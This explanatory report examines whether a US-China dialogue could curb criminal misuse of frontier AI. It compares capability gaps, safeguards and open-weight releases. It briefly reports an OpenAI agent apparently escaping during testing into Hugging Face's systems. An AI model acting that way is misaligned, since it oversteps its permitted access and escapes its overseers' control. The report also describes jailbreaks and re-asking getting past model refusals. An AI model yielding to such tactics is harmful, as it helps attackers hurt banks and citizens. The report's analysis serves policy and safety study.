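# Can the United States and China limit AI misuse by talking while both are near the frontier?

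## What would a US-China dialogue on AI misuse try to limit?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an artificial intelligence model to cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack or an attack with a biological weapon. The most worrying models are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They can write text and code, answer expert questions and, when run as "agents", carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. American and Chinese companies build the vast majority of them, as Chan notes in *AI risks from non-state actors*. The two governments compete hard for the lead, but a criminal gang or terrorist network could use either country's models to attack banks, power grids and citizens in both countries.

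In September 2026 the United States and China set up an official dialogue on AI. Whether such talks can reduce misuse depends a good deal on how one defines "misuse" and "talks".

### What counts as misuse

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use means that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm. Malfunctions cause harm that nobody intended, as when a model gives bad medical advice or an agent slips out of its operators' control. Systemic risks, such as lost jobs and weaker critical thinking, come from the spread of AI through society, even where each model does what its user asked. The remedies for these risks have little in common. For example, a filter that blocks requests for malicious code does not prevent a wrong diagnosis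 or help a graduate find a first job.

The same event can be an accident or misuse, depending on whether someone intended it. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Xiao treats this as an unexpected failure, but it would have been misuse if a criminal had sent the agent there.

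Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, applies the three categories to the US-China talks and picks out "misuse by nonstate actors" as the clearest opening for early cooperation. A nonstate actor is a person or group not acting for a government, so this category is narrower than the international report's, which also includes hackers with ties to states. The narrower category is attractive because neither government has to discuss its own hackers, but it leaves out part of the problem. It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether an attacker is acting for a state. Qi Haotian, replying to Chan, lists the difficulty of working out who is behind an attack among the things that make AI misuse dangerous.

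Misuse here concerns people whom neither government commands, so military use by the two states is a separate subject. On military use, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should always take part in decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

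Chinese and international experts draw these boundaries in roughly the same places, which helps negotiators. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a Chinese-led study with a co-lead from Cambridge, has five categories of risk instead of three. It ranks misuse and crime among the most pressing and sets military uses aside. The lists do not match exactly, because the international report puts deliberate manipulation of opinion under malicious use, while the Chinese-led one has a separate heading for the integrity of information. Negotiators could disagree about where manipulation belongs, but they are much less likely to disagree about including crimes such as bank robbery.

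### A bank's software

The useful measure of AI's contribution to an attack is uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model beyond what they could already get from tools such as search engines, textbooks and ordinary hacking software.

A gang that wants to break into a bank's systems has to find a weakness, write code that exploits it, move from the first machine to the ones that matter, and stay unnoticed long enough to do damage. AI models are especially good at the first two steps. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which one AI system, without human help, found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort of an intrusion, stepping in only at critical decisions.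 Chan adds that hundreds or thousands of agents could probe a target in parallel and rewrite their code as the defences respond.

The gang still faces several obstacles. Success at analysing source code does not reliably carry over to systems whose code the attacker cannot see, and banks do not usually publish their code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence ends in December 2025, also describes models that lost track of long attacks and failed to recover from simple errors. Nobody had by then reported a complete real-world attack without human involvement. The need for human involvement now looks like a much weaker barrier. The Hugging Face escape was an accident, but an agent that can get into an outside company's systems by accident may have the skills to do it on request. The bank's own defences may be a stronger obstacle, since it can use the same models to find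 and repair its flaws first. It is still unclear whether this favours attackers or defenders.

Evidence of how much AI helps cyberattackers comes mainly from incident reports and from companies that track hackers. It leaves no real doubt that criminals and state-backed groups use AI. It is much weaker evidence of how many attacks would have failed without AI, because a rise in recorded attacks may also reflect better detection or something unrelated to AI.

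### A biological weapon

For biology, researchers have run controlled trials, and the results look contradictory at first sight.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices difficult problems to solve at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for some problems. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts who worked without it on three of the four sets of problems where a comparison was possible.

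Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, without being taught how. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core steps, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet. Refusals do not explain the null result, since the models ran without the usual safety filters. The people with AI got further through the intermediate steps, but the models often supplied wrong genetic sequences and wrong reagents, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

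The two findings are compatible if lack of knowledge was never the only obstacle. A would-be attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, none of which a chatbot supplies directly. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) interprets the evidence this way, with AI helping more with desk-based tasks than with laboratory work.

The laboratory trial offers only limited reassurance, though. So few people finished in either group that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models date from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. The participants were also beginners, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that people with some university biology may gain more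 because they can ask sharper questions and judge the answers.

A larger trial suggests caution about how big the danger is. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), 527 teams played the attacker across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The uplift from language models was below the threshold of concern overall but slightly above it for radiological weapons. Biological weapons were the least concerning of the four.

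Before releasing a model, developers ask the narrower question of how much it adds to the help already available. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of whether Beam gave novices more help than Kimi K3 in planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The trial was small and involved no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence about Beam. The choice of baseline is more interesting, because an American company took a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, as the level of help that attackers can already get.

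### Safeguards, and who can apply them

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. They filter what users type and what the model sends back, watch accounts for patterns such as repeated requests for malicious code, and reserve some products for organisations they have vetted. Several developers added stronger safeguards to new models in 2025 because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

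None of these safeguards is fully reliable. Users get past refusals by rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces, and one project mentioned in the *International AI Safety Report* collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards. Stricter filters also block legitimate requests, because a bank's security staff, for example, ask many of the same questions as a burglar.

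Most of these measures also assume that the company keeps the model on computers it controls. With a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude, users send requests over the internet, and the company can log them, ban an account or fix a filter quickly. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters (the "weights"). DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Meta and OpenAI in the United States have released such models. A user with some skill can retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals and then run it offline, where nobody monitors its use. Hosting sites can remove copies, which deters casual users, but nobody can recall the copies that people already have.

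So control over an open-weight model mostly ends on the day of release. Before then, the developer can test the model, hold it back, or remove dangerous material from the training data. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, removing that material can resist later tampering ten times as effectively as defences added after training. A government can raise concerns about a closed model's filters with the company at any time, but with an open-weight model it has to act before release. Any US-China understanding that covered only filters and monitoring would therefore miss the models that are easiest to misuse.

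### From exchanging views to a treaty

"Cooperation" covers arrangements that require very different things of the two governments. The arrangements below are ordered from weakest to strongest, using the bank as the example.

| Form of cooperation | What the two governments would do |
|---|---|
| Exchange of views | Officials explain how worried they are about AI break-ins at banks, and why |
| Exchange of technical information | Specialists share ways to test a model's hacking ability, or signs that give an attacker away |
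| Warning of incidents | Each side alerts the other to a serious attack or a runaway model that could reach it |
| Parallel national rules | Each side makes its own developers test for hacking ability, and promises the other nothing |
| Joint commitment | Both promise the same safeguards, with no agreed way to check |
| Verified treaty | Both accept binding limits and let the other side check them |

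The top three rows count as dialogue because the two governments are sharing information, and either can stop at any time. A joint commitment and a treaty are agreements, which dialogue may or may not produce.

Parallel rules are an awkward case because countries can adopt them without talking. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), gives the example of California, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and Chinese frameworks, which call for rapid reporting of serious ones. California did not need China's consent to adopt its rule. Parallel rules also require very little trust, which is presumably why Qi places them among the first steps, starting with limits on what models will output about chemical and biological weapons. The table ranks the forms by how much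 each requires of the two sides, which need not be the order in which they adopt them.

Official plans so far are limited to dialogue. Both governments said its purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed on a channel for AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Bessent also expects the two sides to share good practice on testing models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In May he had spoken of a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, which sounds closer to a joint commitment.

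Even a warning channel depends on domestic reporting, since a government can only pass on what it hears. The World Internet Conference study of 24 countries found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

What a dialogue can achieve also depends on who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments. Track 2 talks are between experts who do not speak for their governments, such as the dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019, in which Chan and Qi both take part. Track 2 experts can work out what a sensible test for biological uplift looks like, but they cannot oblige anyone to run it. Xiao calls this difficulty an "expertise-authority gap", because companies and universities hold much of the knowledge about frontier AI while governments hold the power to act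 on it. Xiao thinks the main obstacles are now political rather than technical. That judgement deserves slightly less weight because people who take part in expert dialogues have some reason to believe that their half of the job is going well.

### What it would mean for dialogue to work

The minimum standard for success is that the talks continue. Officials keep meeting and answering calls on the incident channel, even after the next dispute over computer chips. This has some value because each government would already know whom to call in a crisis. But the two governments could meet regularly for years without making any model harder to misuse.

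A better test is whether the talks change safeguards. If a developer adds a filter or delays an open-weight release because of something one government told the other, attackers get less help from AI. Outsiders can partly check whether safeguards changed by putting the same dangerous request to a model before and after the talks. It is harder to show that the talks caused the change, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all tightened their safeguards in 2025, when Washington and Beijing were holding no official AI talks.

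People ultimately want fewer or less harmful attacks, but there may never be good evidence of whether a dialogue achieved that. Companies are often too embarrassed to report AI-driven fraud. Biological attacks are so rare that ten years without one would prove little, so researchers have to rely on substitutes such as laboratory trials and forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. This is an informed guess about a hypothetical result, but for biological weapons it is close to the best measure of harm available.

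## How close are the two countries in capability and in safeguards?

Sharing information about misuse makes more sense if the two countries are near parity, with their best models months rather than years apart, because both will soon face the same risks. In 2026 the best American models were still ahead of the best Chinese ones. Estimates of the lead include 3% on one measure and eight months on another, and it is larger for some skills than for others. The countries' safeguards differ more than their models' abilities do.

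### General ability

The most detailed public estimates come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the US Department of Commerce. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. It did about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, at 1260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. The points are a rescaled estimate of each model's ability $\theta$, where the chance of solving a task of difficulty $\delta$ is $1/(1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)})$. CAISI estimated abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on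 16 sets of problems, with equal weight for hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

By June the lag was shorter. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the new model from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) performed like GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The research institute Epoch AI, using its own index of AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

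In July Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, released Kimi K3. It came third on the independent Artificial Analysis index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter. In *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Axios took this as a sign that the usual estimate of America's lead, six to 12 months, was out of date.

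Bloomberg Intelligence, a market research group, put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% by October.

### Why the figures differ

A 3% gap in test scores can coexist with a lag of several months, because many popular tests have become too easy to separate the best models. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100% on one set of competition mathematics problems. In PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, models rewrite software in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. An average that included enough easy tests would make the two models look almost identical.

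User votes are also weak evidence of which model could plan a break-in, because most everyday questions don't need a frontier model. On LMArena, where people compare two anonymous answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 27.7 points in spring 2026, according to the Geopolitechs newsletter article *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* That lead means people preferred the American answer about 54% of the time. On expert-level questions the lead was 46.3 points, or about 57%.

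The measured gap also depends on who picks the tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind, compared with eight in CAISI's. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), counts 30 on which Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 but only 12 on which it beat Claude Fable 5. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included private ones, which developers cannot easily train for.

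CAISI has an interest of its own, though. It published an evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, and in an announcement from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick praised the evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". Readers can reasonably trust CAISI's scores more than its political superiors' descriptions of them.

CAISI's eight-month estimate of the lag compares only models that the public could use, so it leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then offering only to selected users. Testers also tend to measure the lag just after a Chinese company releases a new model, when the lag is shortest.

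### Hacking ability

General scores are a poor guide to misuse, because skill in competition mathematics does little to help criminals hack a bank. CAISI measured hacking separately with ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets the flawed software and the official fix, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available marks, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview.

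The same gap looks short when measured in months. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. But American models improved so quickly at hacking in spring 2026 that a Chinese model that matched the best American model from February was still far below the best one from April.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar estimate with different tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on 70 short hacking tasks, and a model almost seven months older on a long simulated attack. AISI considers the long attack weaker evidence because it ran few such simulations. But the long attack is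 probably more relevant to the gang's chances, since a real break-in also requires many steps in a row.

Those few months are the time that a bank has to repair its flaws before attackers can download a similar model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to its own researchers, some trusted partners and vetted security specialists. The model could find unknown flaws in software and, reportedly, quickly combine them into working attacks. According to Geopolitechs, Anthropic said it limited access because most of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired. Anthropic also started a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software.

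Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's simulation of an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and within weeks AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Ten attempts each are too few to show that either model is better, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was short at best.

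Some sceptics concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated, since GPT-5.5 had similar skills and its launch caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them. *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) reports that security researchers said the same month that GLM-5.2 was on par with Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios. A model can match another at finding flaws but be much worse at turning them into attacks, as GLM-5.2 was on ExploitBench.

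Kimi K3 came closer to the best American models in July. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. It was much further behind at writing exploits. The best American models were able to run arbitrary code on the target for an average of 20 of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, may explain this. That is plausible, because it is hard for a model to learn skills this way when filters keep them out of the other model's outputs.

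Kimi K3 improved on one of the weaknesses that had made long attacks unreliable in 2025. The security research firm Irregular reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model kept track of an attack and recovered from failed approaches more consistently than GLM-5.2. In October, Irregular found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the firm's best result for any open model, though still behind the leading closed ones.

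The newest and most important result comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December. Moonshot's latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on the easiest network in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither broke into the hardest network.

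Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking benchmarks. So the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro had probably reached Mythos Preview's level in network attacks by October, about six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in spring that China might be six to 12 months behind. It is less clear whether Kimi K3.1 Pro has also caught up at writing exploits, where Kimi K3 was weakest.

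| Tester and date | Chinese model | Skill | American model of similar ability | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
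| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Long network attacks | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 months (5 until the weights came out) |

No one was defending these simulated networks, so the results do not show that either country's models could break into a well-defended bank. The frontier has also advanced, and AISI had already found that two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, could break into the network that neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could breach. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier models in 2027.

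### Biology

The evidence for biology is much thinner, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other skills from its hacking tests. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on a test of practical virology knowledge, above a human average of 22.6%. The Chinese site Huxiu carried the report in translation. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so the model is old by this field's standards.

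CAISI's general science tests suggest that the lag in knowledge is now small. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. On a harder set of olympiad problems, they scored 74.5% and 83.0%, respectively. Neither test measures whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

The lag may matter less for biology, because a model that is six months better at answering questions does not supply the materials and laboratory skill that novices lack. The more important question is whether models anyone can download already give an attacker most of the help a model can give.

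### Safeguards

CAISI published its first large comparison of safeguards in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test.

The July 2026 results for GLM-5.2 are more mixed. CAISI gave it 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious purpose, and tried the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with and without the jailbreak, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. It also resisted every publicly known attempt to hijack it while working as a user's agent. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to build exploits on ten ExploitBench tasks without stating a criminal purpose, though such requests can be legitimate.

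The difference between the countries is clearer in biology. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI counted an answer as compliance without checking whether it was correct, so the test is a better measure of how readily the models answer than of how dangerous their answers are.

In all these comparisons, CAISI tested the American models with the companies' filters switched on, as the public uses them. It ran the Chinese models on its own computers with no added filters, as someone who had downloaded them would. It did not test Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own online services, which may be stricter. This method is a fair test of what an attacker can get, because an attacker can download the models, but a less fair test of how careful Chinese companies are, because some of the measured difference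 comes from open release.

Tests by Britain's AISI found similar results for hacking. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI overcame this by asking again. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing, even without a jailbreak or modification. Z.ai published no safeguard results of its own for GLM-5.2, so it is hard to know what the company tested before release.

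Chinese researchers do test for these dangers. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also builds models, evaluated 18 models from both countries. It tested for hacking, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between models. In each area the researchers set a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for intolerable danger. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line. Several American developers said much the same about their own models that year. The hacking result is now badly out of date. Still, it is encouraging for a dialogue that a Chinese institute looked for the same dangers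 and was willing to publish an uncomfortable finding.

### Chips, money and open weights

American developers have more computing power, partly because of US export controls on chips. Bloomberg Intelligence says they use plentiful Nvidia chips to push performance as far as possible, while Chinese companies work more efficiently and may give up some performance. American developers also have more money. The Chinese developer Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, about the size of Anthropic's programme to secure software against Mythos-class models.

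Despite these disadvantages, Chinese companies are not far from the frontier. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4, and Lambert says Moonshot built it with "far, far fewer resources" than Anthropic or OpenAI have. Investors raised Z.ai's market value from $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July. China also has several leading developers. CAISI found that Moonshot had the country's strongest model in November 2025, and DeepSeek, then Z.ai, then Moonshot again took the lead in the first seven months of 2026. Beijing would therefore have to influence at least three developers to change the safeguards on China's best models.

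Efficiency also makes attacks cheaper. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro made less progress for that price, but a patient attacker could afford to run it many times. Each successful attack with the much stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

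The two countries differ most in how their companies release their best models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are open-weight, while the American models that testers compare them with are closed. American companies also publish weights, but usually not those of their strongest models. The lag between the two countries is therefore now nearly the same as the lag between closed and open models, which Epoch AI puts at an average of four months since January 2026. When a Chinese developer catches up with an American one, criminals everywhere usually get the new ability soon afterwards, without working safeguards.

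### Where both countries are near the frontier

Both countries are near the frontier in hacking, if a gap of four to seven months counts as near. The best American models are clearly ahead, perhaps by a lot in writing exploits, but that lead lasts about as long as a big company might need to fix its software. The two countries could plausibly be equal in the capabilities that matter for biological misuse, but these have been poorly measured. Chinese models have much of the relevant scientific knowledge, and what they still lack compared with American models may not be what stops an attacker.

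The two countries are not close in safeguards, because American companies keep control of their best models, while Chinese companies mostly give up control by publishing the weights. Any talks would therefore be between governments that face similar dangers but have very different means of controlling them.

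## Why might similar capabilities make dialogue worthwhile?

One argument for dialogue is that attackers can choose which country's models to use. If an American and a Chinese model are both good enough to help a gang break into a bank, strict safeguards on only one country's models would mostly lead the gang to use the other's.

### Safety arbitrage

Chan calls this "safety arbitrage". Malicious users exploit a difference in strictness between two countries' models, much as traders exploit a difference in price between two markets. An attacker could therefore use a capable but poorly guarded Chinese model against a bank in New York, however strict American models are, or a poorly guarded American model against a bank in Shanghai. Chan concludes that each government has an interest in the other's safeguards, even as they compete. Qi Haotian agrees, and adds that a government that helps prevent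 such attacks is protecting itself rather than making a concession to its rival.

Zheng Lefeng, who also takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, argues in a reply to Chan that AI misuse should be an easier subject than military or economic disputes. In Zheng's view, neither country has to hold back its own AI, because the aim is to keep the most dangerous abilities from third parties. This is a little too simple, because the surest way to do that is to withhold a model's weights, and Chinese companies win users by publishing theirs.

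American models are stricter than Chinese ones. According to *Red Lines*, agents running on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on American models. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tests models and advises on AI safety, found a difference in the same direction in 2025. In *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, it rated OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models as consistently low in risk, while the risk from DeepSeek's, Alibaba's and MiniMax's models spiked and later fell.

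There is much less evidence about how attackers choose between models. The attacker who automated most of an intrusion in 2025 used a model whose developer noticed and reported the intrusion, perhaps because no less closely watched model was good enough. Whether attackers can avoid safeguards by switching models also depends on the skill they need. Kimi K3, for example, was so far behind the best American models at writing exploits that an attacker who needed that skill still had to get past American safeguards, whatever Chinese developers did.

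For other kinds of misuse, the two countries may have depended on each other's safeguards for some time. Qi thinks the worst dangers tend to come from AI combined with weak oversight, such as in a badly supervised laboratory that can get materials from abroad, rather than from the most advanced AI capabilities. If Qi is right, an attacker may not need a frontier model, and a gap of a few months between the two countries' best models matters less.

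The least guarded model isn't necessarily Chinese, either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe, and ranks Mistral last. The index grades companies on their governance and research as well as their risk assessments, so it is only a rough guide to which model would help a criminal. But it supports Zheng's main reservation, which is that US-China cooperation is necessary but far from sufficient because attackers can go to the least regulated system anywhere. Zheng calls this problem "security arbitrage".

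### Learning from each other's tests

In May 2026, Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expected Chinese models to match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 soon and to pose comparable risks (*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro probably reached that level in network attacks by October. So a danger that testers find in an American model in spring may well turn up in a Chinese one by autumn, and the Chinese developer would benefit from knowing what to look for.

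Singer would start with testing. Neither country has settled on an AI equivalent of the crash tests that carmakers run before selling a car. Existing tests are immature, and models keep changing after release as developers update them and users discover new abilities. The two governments could compare how they organise "red teams", which deliberately try to make a model misbehave so that the company can fix its weaknesses before others exploit them.

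While American models lead, most of the useful warnings would go from Washington to Beijing. Washington would still gain, because a Chinese developer that knows what to test for can act before it publishes a model's weights.

A sceptic could reply that researchers already learn from each other without official talks. Shanghai AI Laboratory published its tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's. Official talks would add most where results are too sensitive to publish, but Singer thinks neither side should share many of those results, especially in biology. That leaves governments fairly little to discuss, mainly how to test and which dangers to test for first.

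### A game of assurance

A small game with invented numbers makes the argument about safeguards more precise. Suppose each country loses 100 if an attack succeeds, perhaps because a big bank failing in either country would disrupt markets worldwide. The chance of a successful attack is 10% if any capable model lacks safeguards and 2% if they all have them. A country that adds safeguards loses 3, through slower releases and annoyed customers.

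If both countries guard their models, each spends 3 on safeguards and expects to lose another 2 from attacks, for a total of 5. If neither does, each expects to lose 10. If only one does, it spends 3 on safeguards and still expects to lose 10, because the attacker uses the other country's model. The table lists the American total first and the Chinese total second.

| | China guards | China does not guard |
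|---|---|---|
| United States guards | 5, 5 | 13, 10 |
| United States does not guard | 10, 13 | 10, 10 |

The United States does better by guarding if China guards (5 instead of 10), and by not guarding if China doesn't (10 instead of 13). China faces the same choice. So "both guard" and "neither guards" are each stable, because neither country gains by changing course alone. The two could stay stuck at 10 each for years, even though both would prefer 5.

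Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither country wants to cheat if it expects the other to guard against AI misuse, so the only thing missing is confidence in the other side. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

Neither government needs much confidence in the other for guarding to be worthwhile. If Washington thinks that China will guard with probability $p$, the United States' expected loss from guarding is $5p + 13(1-p)$, which is less than 10 whenever $p$ is above 3/8. Talks would therefore only have to make each government more than 37.5% confident that the other will guard, without proving anything about the other's safeguards.

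Promises are also fairly believable in this game. A country that secretly plans not to guard its model has no reason to lie about it, because one unguarded model keeps the chance of an attack at 10% even if the other country guards its own. This stops being true if safeguards slow a country down and let its rival get ahead.

### When one country is far ahead

If Chinese models were too weak to help an attacker, only American safeguards would matter. The United States would lose 5 if it guarded and 10 if it did not, so it would guard whatever China did and have no need to talk. Near parity, the leader's own safeguards are no longer enough, which gives it a reason to talk.

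The change is gradual. Treat the numbers as costs and chances over a year, and suppose that an unguarded Chinese model catches up partway through it, so that American safeguards work only until then. If the American lead lasts for a fraction $L$ of the year, guarding alone costs $3 + 2L + 10(1-L)$, which is less than 10 when $L$ is above 3/8, or four and a half months. If the lead is longer than that, the United States should guard whatever China does, but if it is shorter, the choice depends on what the United States expects China to do. Recent estimates of the lag in hacking fall on both sides of this threshold, but different invented numbers would change the threshold.

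This may help explain why the simple game doesn't match what companies do now. American companies already guard their best models while Chinese companies publish weights with few working safeguards, which is the 13-and-10 outcome that is unstable in the game. One reason could be that the American lead has so far been long enough to make safeguards worthwhile even if China has none. Companies presumably also want to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, which the game leaves out. But if the lead is the main reason, the case for American safeguards weakens as China catches up, unless China adopts some too.

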